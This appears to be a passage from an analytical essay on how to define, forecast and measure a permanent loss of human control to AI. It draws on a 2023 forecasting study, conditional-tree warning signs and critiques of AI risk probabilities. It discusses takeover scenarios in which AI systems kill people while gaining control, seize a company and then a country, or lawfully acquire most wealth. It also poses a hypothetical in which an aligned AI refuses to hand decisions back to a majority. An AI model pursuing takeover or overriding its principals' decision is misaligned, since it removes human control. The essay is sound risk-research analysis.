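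An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted if world output stayed below 1 trillion dollars a year (in 2022 prices), or world population below 1 million, for at least a million years beginning before 2100. The median probability that concerned participants gave to an existential catastrophe fell from 25 per cent at the start of the study to 20 per cent at the end, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

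The thresholds are exact, but nobody in 2100 could apply the one for collapse, because it would take a million years to see whether the collapse lasted. The institute also counts a catastrophe as caused by AI only if more than 80 per cent of a chosen panel of researchers would believe that it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. This rule explains what the question means, but nobody could apply it after an extinction, because there would be no researchers left to ask.

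The economic threshold is very low. One sceptic calculated that it implied a fall in output of more than 99 per cent, the death of at least 85 per cent of humanity and almost no economic power for the survivors. An uncontrolled outcome could easily raise output instead. In the production web story, the automated companies produce more than the human economy ever did, so output would rise further above the threshold as people lost influence.

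A member of the institute later explained that it had first wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, which also includes an "unrecoverable dystopia" and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The institute interviewed experts but could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for either. Its concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the definition covers only about a quarter of the catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He thinks the economy would typically grow enormously and that whoever held power would keep some humans alive. In one of his examples, AI systems kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while taking over, then leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, which would still support a huge population. In another, AI systems gain control of an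 AI company and then of a powerful country, but mass killing never helps them, because at first it would offend human allies they need and later they are strong enough without it.

In his most peaceful example, AI systems receive some legal rights after a negotiation, compete in the economy, respect ordinary property and eventually earn most of the world's wealth and power without violence. Greenblatt counts this as a takeover, but if the systems had no common plan and went on competing afterwards, it would be an uncontrolled outcome. It would not count as a catastrophe under the study's definition. Greenblatt also said that catastrophes without a takeover, such as humanity going collectively insane, probably wouldn't shrink the economy or the population enough to meet that definition either.

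Someone who shares Greenblatt's view and forecasts 5 per cent on the study's question would give catastrophic AI takeover as a whole about 20 per cent. Multiplying the concerned group's 20 per cent by four would be a mistake, because its members seem to have expected much deadlier takeovers than Greenblatt does. Their median forecast was a 32 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 1 per cent among the sceptics. The institute also thought its definition had captured much of what the concerned group feared.

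The definition affected at least one forecast. A concerned participant went from 65 to 55 per cent after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people do not soon die out, for example because the AI keeps some humans to trade with distant aliens. The participant put a takeover without extinction at about 10 per cent. Most or all of the drop could therefore have come from what the question counted, but a reader who saw only the two forecasts would think this person had become more hopeful.

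### The study's looser questions

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider range of outcomes by 2100, which it intended to be mutually exclusive. Well-being here is the score from 0 to 10 that people in the median country give their own lives. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) | Counted as bad? |
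|---|---|---|---|
| Humans deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | Yes |
| AI deliberately causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% | Yes |
| AI causes extinction that neither humans nor AI intended | 3% | 0.01% | Yes |
| Population falls below half its 2023 level because of AI, without extinction | 5% | 1% | Yes |
| AI in wide use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% | No |
| AI in wide use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% | No |
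| Well-being below 4, mainly because humans use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% | Yes |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because AI lowers it without intentional human direction | 1% | 2.5% | Yes |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 4% | 20.4% | No |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% | No |
| Other | 4% | 1% | No |

Two of the options come close to an uncontrolled outcome. One is unintended extinction, which could happen if profit-seeking AI systems released so much carbon dioxide that most of the Earth became uninhabitable. This resembles Critch's industrial dehumanization, except that Critch also includes people who knowingly contribute to it. The other is low well-being without intentional human direction, which covers misalignment, accidents, side effects and "other decentralized effects on society". It would also include an AI takeover that left people alive but miserable.

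Surprisingly, the sceptics gave that second option 2.5 per cent, more than the concerned group did and more than 40 times the total of their own medians for the three kinds of extinction. People who think AI extinction is very unlikely may therefore still see a noticeable risk of a bad future that nobody directs. The evidence is thin, since there were only 11 sceptics and the institute had to discard one person's answers to this question, but it suggests that a headline figure of 0.12 per cent leaves out most of what the sceptics feared.

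Survey respondents also estimated the chance that at least one of the six bad outcomes would happen in the next 1,000 years. The two groups' estimates were much closer here, at 40 per cent for the concerned and 30 per cent for the sceptics, but the groups disagreed about when such an outcome would happen.

| Period | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
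| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of the six in 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns need not add up to 100.)

None of the survey's six outcomes is defined as a loss of control. If people had no say in anything but rated their lives at 9 out of 10, that future would fall in the survey's best category. Such ratings are quite possible during the good years of the production web, even if disaster follows after 2100.

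One further question did ask about control: when did participants expect to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023? The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean they thought it less than 50 per cent likely ever to happen.

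The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90 per cent. They still put the date so late because they thought that many important tasks might need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. Some also expected humans and AI to merge gradually, in a way that fits none of the study's questions. If most people had machine parts in their brains by 2300, it would be hard to say whether one had displaced the other.

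The displacement question comes closest to asking about loss of control, but it depends on when the participants themselves would agree, and almost certainly none of them will be alive in 2450. The comparison with other species is vague, because humans could wipe out elephants fairly easily but have failed to get rid of rats. The question also doesn't distinguish one AI in charge from thousands of AI systems with no one in charge.

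The answers suggest that many participants did not regard displacement as a disaster in itself. The median concerned participant expected displacement by 2045 but gave only a 35 per cent chance of any of the six bad outcomes before 2100. Some said they did not necessarily see displacement as bad.

### A loss without a date

A forecasting question with a deadline needs an event that happens either before or after the deadline. A military takeover is such an event, but a gradual loss of control may consist of millions of small changes, many of which will feel like gains. Someone who types one sentence and gets back a finished film has gained power in one obvious sense, but the AI has made nearly every decision about what the film contains. As one reader of the gradual disempowerment debate pointed out, the human share of what happens can keep shrinking without anyone feeling thwarted.

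Another reader offered European colonialism as a counterexample. It took several hundred years, but the decisive episodes were fairly quick and involved open attacks with better weapons, often with help from local allies. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec empire in about two years. If AI follows this pattern, historians will be able to say when control was lost.

The British takeover of India has no single clear date. The East India Company had traded there for about 150 years before Robert Clive won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and the British Crown took over formal rule only in 1858. A forecaster asked in 1700 whether Indians would lose control of Bengal by 1800 would have needed to know which of these events counted as losing control. In competitive drift there might not even be a battle to mark the loss, because no one would be invading.

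The long middle period can itself also be dangerous. One sceptic in the 2023 study raised a forecast from 0.4 to 1.1 per cent, partly out of concern about a time when AI systems increasingly control people but are not yet clearly superior. Neither side would then be sure of winning a conflict. If forecasters can say only that humans are in control or that AI is, neither answer fits those years.

### How much control people have now

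When no single event marks the loss of control, a forecaster can set a threshold instead. Suppose AI systems own 1 per cent of the world's wealth in 2030, and the ratio of their wealth to human wealth doubles every three years. They would own 50 per cent in about 2050, 90 per cent in about 2059 and 99 per cent in about 2070. Someone certain of this path would have to give "loss of control by 2055" a probability of 100 per cent if the threshold was half of all wealth, and zero if it was 90 per cent. The forecast therefore depends on which threshold the forecaster picks, and no fact about the world shows which is right.

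Wealth is also only a stand-in for control. Governments have begun to write rules about losing control of AI, including California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Researchers studying how governments could prepare found that policymakers still had no definition of loss of control that they could act on.

One critic of the gradual disempowerment argument tried to make the idea of human control concrete by asking what people can do today. In the strongest sense, humanity has control if anything that everybody chooses will happen, but this is hard to test because people never all choose the same thing. A weaker test is whether most citizens of a country could get a company to switch off a particular data centre and stop running a particular AI model.

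The critic thought this test already fails. In a liberal democracy, laws and procedures protect the company, so a majority can't reliably get its way. Even a supermajority might not, and it certainly couldn't do so quickly. If control means that majorities get what they want, people lost it long before AI, and wealth and concentrated power explain the loss better than machines do.

Someone else replied that a supermajority could usually manage it if people cared enough. Voters would elect a Congress that agreed with them, and it would pass a law that the president would probably support. They added that a supermajority could still fail if it left out most of the powerful people, but that this would show that some humans have more power than others, not that all humans have lost it. The critic answered that representatives often do not share their voters' wishes, and that most people's lack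 of control is a problem whoever has the power.

The objection holds against the original test, but it is much weaker if the test is whether any group of people, using whatever institutions exist, could get the data centre switched off. Judges who overrule a majority are still people. A dictator who can shut down a data centre with one phone call has taken control from other people, but humans as a whole have not lost it. Under this version, the answer is yes today and would still be yes after most human power grabs, so the test separates them from an outcome in which no one is in control.

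By the end of the production web story, people might still be able to switch off the machines but would starve if they did. Today's cities would also be in serious trouble without electricity, yet few people would say that the power grid controls them. A forecaster would have to decide how much hardship a shutdown may cause before people count as unable to carry it out, and that threshold would again be arbitrary.

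Greenblatt proposed testing instead whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The institute called this a helpful direction. Such a test can show that control has been lost even if nobody has died. In his example of lawful competition, the economy grows and nobody breaks the law, but at some point people are safe only because the AI systems leave them alone. The test would detect that change, which would not show up in measures of output and population.

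But a government can have the power to harm people without controlling them. A few governments already have enough nuclear weapons to kill most people in many other countries, and those countries still largely run their own affairs. The test also suits an AI takeover better than an outcome that no one controls. Suppose 10,000 AI systems run the economy and compete with one another. Any system that attacked people might lose customers, allies or legal protection, and the others might stop it. No system could harm humans at will, but humans might still be unable to change what the systems were doing together.

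### Whether people could still turn back

People can seldom tell whether a loss of control is lasting until they try to reverse it. One commenter compared this to a failing bank, which can look sound for a long time and then collapse suddenly. Nobody can be sure that an organisation can do something until it tries, and it may find out too late that it can't.

Such attempts give clear evidence only when they succeed. If a government orders a thousand AI-run companies to close and they close, people clearly had that much control. If the companies stay open, people may have lost control for good, or the order may have been badly written and a better one might work next year. If no government tries, there is no evidence either way, so decades could pass calmly whether people had full control or none.

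People who doubt the danger have a reasonable argument that someone would try to stop it in time. One of them noted that few people took airport security very seriously before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the American government did more than enough afterwards. On this view, institutions react strongly once a threat does real damage, so a gradual threat would give them plenty of chances to respond. The threat to fear is a sudden one that could destroy them before they react.

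An essay on "disempowerment spirals" describes how that reaction might fail. When organised crime slowly takes over a city, it frightens witnesses, bribes police officers and gains a reputation that silences its opponents. Each step leaves the city less able to resist the next. A society needs to notice a threat, agree on a response and carry it out, and the threat can weaken its ability to do any of these. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government could still do all three. If AI systems supplied most of the news and advice and ran most of the agencies, their effects might be hardest to notice where they were worst.

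The same essay argues that a spiral passes a critical threshold well before the victim is powerless, but that people usually can't say when. There may be several thresholds. A society might become unable to restore human jobs in one decade and unable to change its government in another.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, proposed that the date that matters is the point of no return, which he defined as the day when people who work to reduce AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce" it. That day could come years before any AI has political control. Two of his examples don't require an AI that seeks power. In one, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can find the political support to slow them down. In the other, AI tools for persuasion damage public debate so badly that governments never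 take the risk seriously.

This definition is useful for planning. Someone who expects to finish a degree in 2034 has reason to care if the last good chance to help comes in 2032. The definition works less well as a test of whether humanity has lost control, because it depends on what a particular group can do. Safety researchers might no longer be able to affect the outcome while a president could still order a shutdown.

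A critic made this problem precise with a falling ball. Take a ball of 1 kilogram that starts from rest and ignore air resistance. Its momentum after t seconds is 9.8t, in kilogram-metres per second. If a net can stop a ball with a momentum of up to X, then the last moment to catch it is

t = X / 9.8.

A net with X = 19.6 has to catch the ball within 2 seconds, and a net with X = 49 has to catch it within 5 seconds, so the same ball, falling the same way, has two different points of no return. The critic argued that the date of an AI takeover is a fact about the world, but that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible actions. Real influence over the future is also so complicated that there may be no single date when it is lost. A pessimist could say that people lost part of their chance when OpenAI started, or when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not give up his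 other work to work on alignment in 1960.

Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return depends on who "we" are. He said he had meant to measure the loss against the influence people have now, so the point comes when most of that influence has gone. This rules out a date of 1960, but it causes a problem when the loss is slow. If human influence shrinks by 10 per cent a year and counts as lost when only a tenth remains, someone measuring from 2026 puts the point of no return about 22 years later, in 2048. Someone measuring from 2036 starts from the smaller amount left by then and gets 2058. The date keeps moving later if everyone measures from the present, so a forecasting question would have to fix the starting year.

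Kokotajlo himself noted that people might lose influence gradually rather than on one day, and that the loss may have begun years ago. But one reader argued that people learn more about a problem as it develops, so they may gain some ability to solve it. The chance to steer shrinks or grows in a given year depending on which of these happens faster.

The "soft" point of no return, discussed in response to *AI Timelines and Points of No Return*, is the point at which people could in theory still switch off powerful AI systems but no longer have enough geopolitical will to do it. A reader objected that there was already too little will at the time of writing, but more might appear later and then vanish again, so losing it would hardly be a point of no return.

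The objection seems right about the name, but the soft version still describes a real situation. Countries can be technically able to act and yet remain stuck for 50 years because each waits for the others. A forecaster could ask whether control has been absent for a fixed period, such as 20 years, without claiming that it could never return. The answer would be less informative about permanence, since people might still recover in the twenty-first year.

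### Whether losing control is bad

Even a perfect test for loss of control would not show that a catastrophe had happened. Davidson objects that the gradual disempowerment paper seems to treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He thinks humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that well-aligned AI could be better in all these respects, and that refusing to hand decisions to it might be a grave mistake. Handing them over could even increase people's effective control, because more of what they want would happen.

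The paper warns that institutions might come to see human decisions as an inefficiency or a security risk. Davidson thinks that view would be reasonable by then, and asks readers to imagine a ten-year-old making big decisions. His argument depends on strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. Without that evidence, he would want a human to remain the final owner of any AI-run company.

One reply is that a good future could be one in which AI systems make 99 per cent of the decisions, and that the percentage alone is not a problem if those decisions reflect what people want. But people used to this arrangement would be in a bad position if the AI had deceived them, or if its aims slowly drifted from theirs. A good handover and a disastrous one would both feel like progress in the early years, and could look the same.

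The best way to distinguish handing over control from losing it is to ask whether people could take the decisions back. A patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up control only for an afternoon. If control means the collective capacity to set and reset goals, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests, then a handover that people can cancel is not a loss. Davidson's ten-year-old will grow up and take over the decisions from the parents, but humans might never catch up with AI, so the comparison doesn't show when they would take over.

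The difficult case is an aligned AI that refuses to give decisions back. Suppose a large majority votes to take back control of the economy, and the AI correctly predicts that millions would die in the resulting shortages. The AI would have to choose between respecting people's control and protecting their lives. If it refused, people who agreed about every fact could still disagree about whether the refusal was a catastrophe.

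Consent does not show that humanity kept control either. In the 2023 study, it would not count as a catastrophe if all humans chose to become digital beings, even though biological humans would disappear. That is sensible if people really choose. But under competitive drift, they might all convert within a generation because nobody with a biological brain could find work or keep up with their neighbours. It would be strange to say that humanity had decided this, even though each person had agreed to it.

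Greenblatt tried to write the value judgement into his criterion. Under it, AI control would count as a catastrophe only if people had not meant the AI systems to be successors, or if the people who appointed them would later have strong reason to regret it. He thought it unfortunate that the wording had to be so complicated. He also accepted that people might disagree about his peaceful examples, in which everyone alive could have a full life and reasonable resources. He counted them as existential catastrophes because AI systems that do not share human interests would control most of what humanity could ever have achieved.

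The table applies three of the tests to the present and to four possible futures. In the last row, people hand most decisions to aligned AI and could take them back.

| Situation | Catastrophe by the 2023 definition? | Could a majority reliably get a data centre switched off? | Could AI systems harm humans at will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | No | Disputed | No |
| AI kills everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
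| A dictator commands obedient AI | No | No | Only on the dictator's orders |
| Many AI systems lawfully gain most wealth and power | No | Probably not | Perhaps, if they act together |
| Aligned AI makes most decisions and would return them | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the tests singles out the case in which many AI systems gain power lawfully. The 2023 definition does not cover it. The majority test groups it with the dictator's rule and arguably with the present situation, and the test of harm may group it with the aligned AI that would return control. A forecaster could combine the tests, but would still have to say which of the resulting futures are bad.

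An estimate of catastrophe therefore needs two numbers, the probability of losing control and the probability that this loss would be catastrophic. Suppose two forecasters both think humans have a 60 per cent chance of permanently losing control this century. One thinks 10 per cent of those futures would be catastrophes, perhaps because they expect most to contain well-aligned AI and happy people. The other thinks 80 per cent would be, perhaps because they consider losing the ability to choose a disaster in itself. They would report 6 and 48 per cent. Someone who saw only those figures would probably guess that the forecasters disagreed about how soon AI will outcompete humans or how well governments will respond, even though they might agree on both.

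## Forecasting warning signs instead of the final outcome

Because a permanent loss of control is hard to define and date, some forecasters ask about a nearer event that anyone can check. They estimate how likely that event is, and then how much it would change their estimate of the final outcome. Doctors similarly use a cholesterol test to judge the risk of a heart attack years ahead, but they know from the records of many earlier patients how much a bad result matters. AI catastrophes have no earlier cases, so forecasters can only guess how the nearer event is linked to the final outcome.

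### How the Forecasting Research Institute found its warning signs

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute behind the 2023 study also looked for good warning signs. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks. Most of the experts came through recommendations, and 13 of the 21 put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 above 10 per cent.

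Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first estimated the probability of the final outcome, that AI would bring the world's population below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10 per cent likely to happen by an early date, often 2030, and that would raise this probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best one, estimated the risk again as if it had happened, and did the same for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a branching diagram that shows how the risk changes depending on whether each event happens. The institute offered 1,000 dollars to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

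Most suggestions were too vague to check, so a team at the institute turned them into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The institute chose a shortlist of 13 based partly on their answers, and the same eight people then spent about 20 minutes on each. Eleven concerned experts each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so no question had more than six expert answers.

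Results from the quick round were a poor predictor of those from the longer survey. One question was whether revenue from deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would double every two years until 2030. After a minute's thought, every superforecaster gave answers implying that this question had no value as a warning sign. In the longer survey, it ranked second among the questions for 2030.

Since every tree ended in extinction, the study rated each sign only by what it implied about extinction. One question for 2050 was about failing institutions: a dramatic fall in American charitable giving, or a dramatic rise in corruption in the United States or Europe, or in autocracy worldwide. The experts gave this a 43 per cent chance and the superforecasters 31 per cent, but both groups thought it would barely change the risk of extinction. If the trees had ended in a lasting loss of human control,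 the same question might have ranked near the top.

### What a warning sign is worth

A sign tells a forecaster little if it is almost certain to appear, or if its appearance would change nothing. The institute combines both considerations in a measure called value of information. Let U be the final outcome and c the warning sign. Then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)).

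P(U|c) is the probability of the outcome if the sign appears. D measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q, using natural logarithms:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented case to show what a fairly good sign looks like. A concerned forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent. A certain event has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and the risk would be 6.2 per cent if it happened and 29.7 per cent if it did not. These numbers are consistent, because the two possible risks, weighted by their chances, average out to the present one:

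0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

The event is good news, perhaps a breakthrough in alignment. If it happens, the forecaster's estimate falls by almost 19 points, and D is about 0.123. If it doesn't, the estimate rises by almost 5 points, and D is only about 0.0057. The value of information is therefore

0.20 × 0.123 + 0.80 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.029.

For comparison, imagine an oracle that could say for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. To this forecaster, the oracle's answer would be worth

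−0.25 ln 0.25 − 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ 0.562.

The sign is worth about 5.2 per cent of that.

In a second invented case, a sceptic puts the risk at 1 per cent. A different warning sign, also with a 20 per cent chance of occurring, would raise that estimate to 3.37 per cent if it occurred and lower it to 0.41 per cent if it didn't. By the same method, this sign provides about 9.5 per cent of the information an oracle would, although it never moves the estimate by more than 2.4 points. Someone who is already 99 per cent sure there will be no catastrophe has less left to learn, so a small change counts for more.

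In the 2023 study, at least half of the participants in each group had a question about the years to 2030 that was at least 5 to 10 per cent as informative as an oracle, which still leaves most of the uncertainty in place. Learning the answer to one of the best questions was expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

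Several signs together can be more informative than one. In the conditional-trees study, seven superforecasters judged every combination of four of the top signs. On average, they put the risk of extinction at 0.94 per cent, rising to about 10 per cent if all four signs appeared and falling to about 0.3 per cent if none did.

Conditional estimates are also easy to get wrong. Someone who gives extinction a 1 per cent chance cannot consistently say that a sign is 50 per cent likely and would raise the risk to 10 per cent, because those two numbers alone imply a risk of at least 5 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often made this kind of mistake at first.

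A more basic problem is that the formula starts from P(U), so a forecaster who has never put a probability on an uncontrolled outcome can't calculate how a warning sign should change it. Warning signs help people revise that probability but don't give them an initial one.

### Administrative disempowerment before 2030

The question of whether there will be an "AI-caused administrative disempowerment" ranks first among the questions for 2030, based on both groups' answers. An interviewee first suggested it as a warning in which AI takes away many people's control over their own lives in some administrative matter, for example by blacklisting them, and the response is inadequate. In the final version of the question, any one of the following is enough, in any country.

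| Area | What AI systems would have to do | For how long | Comparison given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Keep at least 1% of the population from all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets | A year | British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 |
| Money | Keep people or organisations in the country from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | A year | Several Chinese banks froze over $5 billion for at least nine months in 2022 |
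| Voting | In a liberal democracy, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, by stopping them from voting or throwing out their votes | One election | Felony convictions bar about 2.5% of voting-age Americans |
| Travel | Restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents, through travel bans or revoked documents | Three months | The American No Fly List held 81,000 people in 2016 |
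| Internet | Restrict more than 10% of the population's access to the internet, or to parts of it that were legal at the time | Three months | None |
| Housing or work | Legally keep more than 5% of citizens from a certain type or area of housing or employment | A year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender register |

The public can also forecast the question on Metaculus and, in a slightly edited version, on Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money. Metaculus' series *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes it alongside three other warning signs and the question about extinction.

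| Forecasters | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 superforecasters in the study (mean) | July 2023 | 16% |
| 5 concerned experts in the study (mean) | By October 2023 | 37% |
| 16 forecasters on Metaculus | January 2025 | 7.9% |
| About 5 traders on Manifold | December 2025 | 34% |

The middle half of the forecasts on Metaculus lay between 3 and 23 per cent. The gap between the two public figures is weak evidence of what people in general expect, because the Manifold market has so few traders that a single bet can move its price a long way, and the figures date from almost a year apart.

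The question's first place also depends heavily on single answers. One superforecaster gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. For that person, the question was worth 25 per cent as much as an oracle. The average over all eight superforecasters was 3.55 per cent, but the other seven averaged only about 0.5 per cent. Three of those seven would not have changed their estimate at all, and one would have lowered it. An outlier also raised the question's score among the experts, though most of them rated it fairly well too.

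A commenter on Manifold objected that the criteria are far from what most people would call administrative disempowerment. The commenter associated the phrase with an AI that takes over a national government through manipulation, blackmail, wealth or deadly force.

The commenter is right that the criteria can be met while people are firmly in control. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 inhabitants, so the answer would be yes if an automated fraud check there froze 400 people's savings for a year. An elected government might also use AI age checks to keep children off social media. If the children made up more than a tenth of the population, someone could argue that this counts under the internet rule, even though voters could reverse this policy or the fraud check.

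But the commenter's alternative, an AI takeover, would miss outcomes that leave no one in control, as the criteria do. Suppose that by 2030 AI systems drafted a country's laws, ran its companies and wrote its news, while everyone could still vote, travel and use their bank accounts. Even if the votes no longer made much difference, none of the criteria would be met and no AI would have seized the government.

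The finished question also leaves out the inadequate response, the part of the original idea closest to a lasting loss. If a faulty system shut 5 per cent of voters out of an election, and parliament then banned the system and held the election again, the answer would still be yes, even though people had shown they could correct a serious mistake.

That omission also makes it harder to tell whether the event signals higher or lower risk. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with this warning as without it. He reasoned that such an event might suggest that AI is dangerous, but might also frighten governments and companies into acting. The institute replied that very few experts had judged the question, and that they may have expected this kind of warning to provoke a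 weak response. In the 2023 study, concerned participants considered a different warning, a series of escalating incidents with many deaths or great damage, and expected it to lower the risk, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

### When a panel has to decide

Metaculus tries to write questions so that everyone knows beforehand which outcomes count. That works best when someone publishes the relevant facts. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list for the funder Open Philanthropy, proposes that a panel called a resolution council use its best judgement to settle questions that no data source can. One such question is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. China probably won't publish the figure, but a panel with enough time could piece together a reasonable estimate.

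The conditional-trees study relies on similar judgements. One of its questions asks whether, by 2030, the researcher Joe Carlsmith will be at least 90 per cent confident that there is an advanced, strategically aware AI that can make plans. If Carlsmith is unavailable, a panel of experts will decide.

A council is much less useful for a question about permanent loss of control. The 2023 list has a question about how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover a very large training run creates, with the caveat that a council would not necessarily know more than the forecasters. Similarly, a council could establish that AI systems ran most ministries in 2040, but not that nobody would ever take the ministries back. Forecasters would then be predicting the council's opinions, and a different council might give a different answer. After a slow loss of control, the council's members might also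 get much of their information from the AI systems they were supposed to judge.

Writing and judging questions also takes a lot of work, which was the main drawback of the conditional-trees method. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which language models do both. This could make it possible to follow hundreds of warning signs with little work, though a language model can't tell whether a loss is permanent any better than a council can.

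### Measuring what people hand over

Some possible signs are quantities that researchers could track every year rather than single events, but experts can agree on a measurement and still disagree about what it means. METR (2025), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, described a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute about AI that speeds up AI research. Researchers had made some progress in measuring that ability, but experts still disagreed about what it would lead to. Faster research could bring the conditions for gradual disempowerment sooner, but it doesn't determine who would be in control when they arrived.

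Labour's share of income is a more relevant warning sign, because the argument for gradual disempowerment begins with people losing their economic value. The 2023 list includes a question about what percentage of GDP will go to salaries in various years from 2028 to 2100. If the American share, long near 60 per cent, fell to 30, employers would depend less on people. The income workers lost might go to a few owners, which would suggest power concentration, or a government might tax and redistribute it. The share could also stay high even as people lost control, if companies paid them well to approve decisions they did not understand.

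In the 2023 study, near-term economic effects were weak signs of an existential catastrophe. But the study counted only extinction and an extreme collapse as existential catastrophes, so this result does not show that economic effects would be weak signs of lost control.

The list also includes a measure of automation, defined as how many fewer hours people would need in a later year to produce what they produced in 2023, or a close substitute. By this kind of measure, machines and software might have automated 95 per cent of the secretarial work of 1960, since people now type their own letters. Farming went through a similar change long before. Humanity kept control over its future through both changes, so even a very high level of automation would be far short of a permanent loss of control.

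Another of its questions is how many working hours people will spend overseeing AI. This measures effort, and a rise or fall would be hard to interpret. More hours might mean that people were checking AI more carefully, or only that there was more AI to check. Fewer hours might mean that the systems had become reliable, or that people had given up on overseeing them.

A more direct approach is to count decisions made without human approval. One question in the conditional-trees study, about company purchasing, resolves as yes if, for example, companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, make on average 10 per cent of their purchases through AI without direct human involvement by 2030. The experts gave this a 54 per cent chance and the superforecasters 35 per cent. If it happened, the four experts who judged the question would on average have multiplied their estimate of extinction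 risk by 1.6, while the superforecasters would have kept theirs about the same. The superforecasters' view seems more reasonable for this threshold, because a company that lets software order its paper and steel can usually put a manager back in charge.

Human sign-off matters more where a mistake cannot be undone. On another question, the superforecasters gave an 18 per cent chance that an official would publicly state that a nuclear power had put AI into its system for controlling or launching nuclear weapons, or planned to. Such a step could lead to an irreversible disaster, but a government could remove the AI the following year, so the statement alone would not show that anyone had lost control for good.

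The least developed measures concern people who let chatbots judge for them. One question for 2070 is whether Americans aged 15 to 64 will spend more than five hours a day, on average, communicating with a single AI system. It would also resolve as yes if most American adults said they communicated more with AI than with other people outside work. Both criteria measure how much people communicate with AI, which is only loosely related to how much they defer to it. Someone could chat with an AI all evening and ignore its advice, while someone else could consult it only once every four years, about how to vote, and always follow its suggestion. A better study would record how often people follow a chatbot's advice against their own first judgement, and whether they can still decide well without it. Even if nearly everyone deferred to chatbots, the loss of control would not be permanent as long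 as people could still stop asking for advice and manage without it.

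## Whether leaving out the number is a mistake

Warning signs can't supply a starting probability for an uncontrolled outcome, and many forecasters never give one. They may be right not to, because publishing an unsupported figure could mislead people more than publishing none. But governments and funders still have to compare dangers, and they will use whatever numbers they can find.

### How much information a number would carry

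The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most thorough case against such figures, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement. A car insurer can use the accident records of similar drivers. Astronomers can calculate how often a huge asteroid should strike, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impact energy relates to frequency. AI catastrophe has no past cases and no theory of that kind, so forecasters have to ask for trust in their own judgement, which a sceptic has little reason to grant without a good track record.

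A forecaster's track record hardly helps either. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment in which two forecasters judge different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so gives a one-in-a-million event a chance of one in a hundred. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would score better. Years of good election forecasts are therefore almost no evidence of whether someone exaggerates the probability of remote catastrophes.

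Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary as widely as one would expect from this argument. In a 2022 tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put this risk at 12 per cent or more by 2100, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less.

Agreement between forecasters may not mean much either. The researcher who posted a rival set of numbers under Christiano's began by setting aside 33 per cent for futures that fit no category. For the other 67 per cent, the researcher allowed a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic misuse and otherwise a 40 per cent chance that AI takes over before anyone solves alignment:

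0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 24%.

The researcher's estimate was close to Christiano's 22%, but the researcher did not take this as confirmation, and guessed that the numbers were close because explicit probabilities carry so little information here. Two people who both think "quite possible, but probably not" may well choose similar figures. Hinton also thinks such figures express little more than gut feeling.

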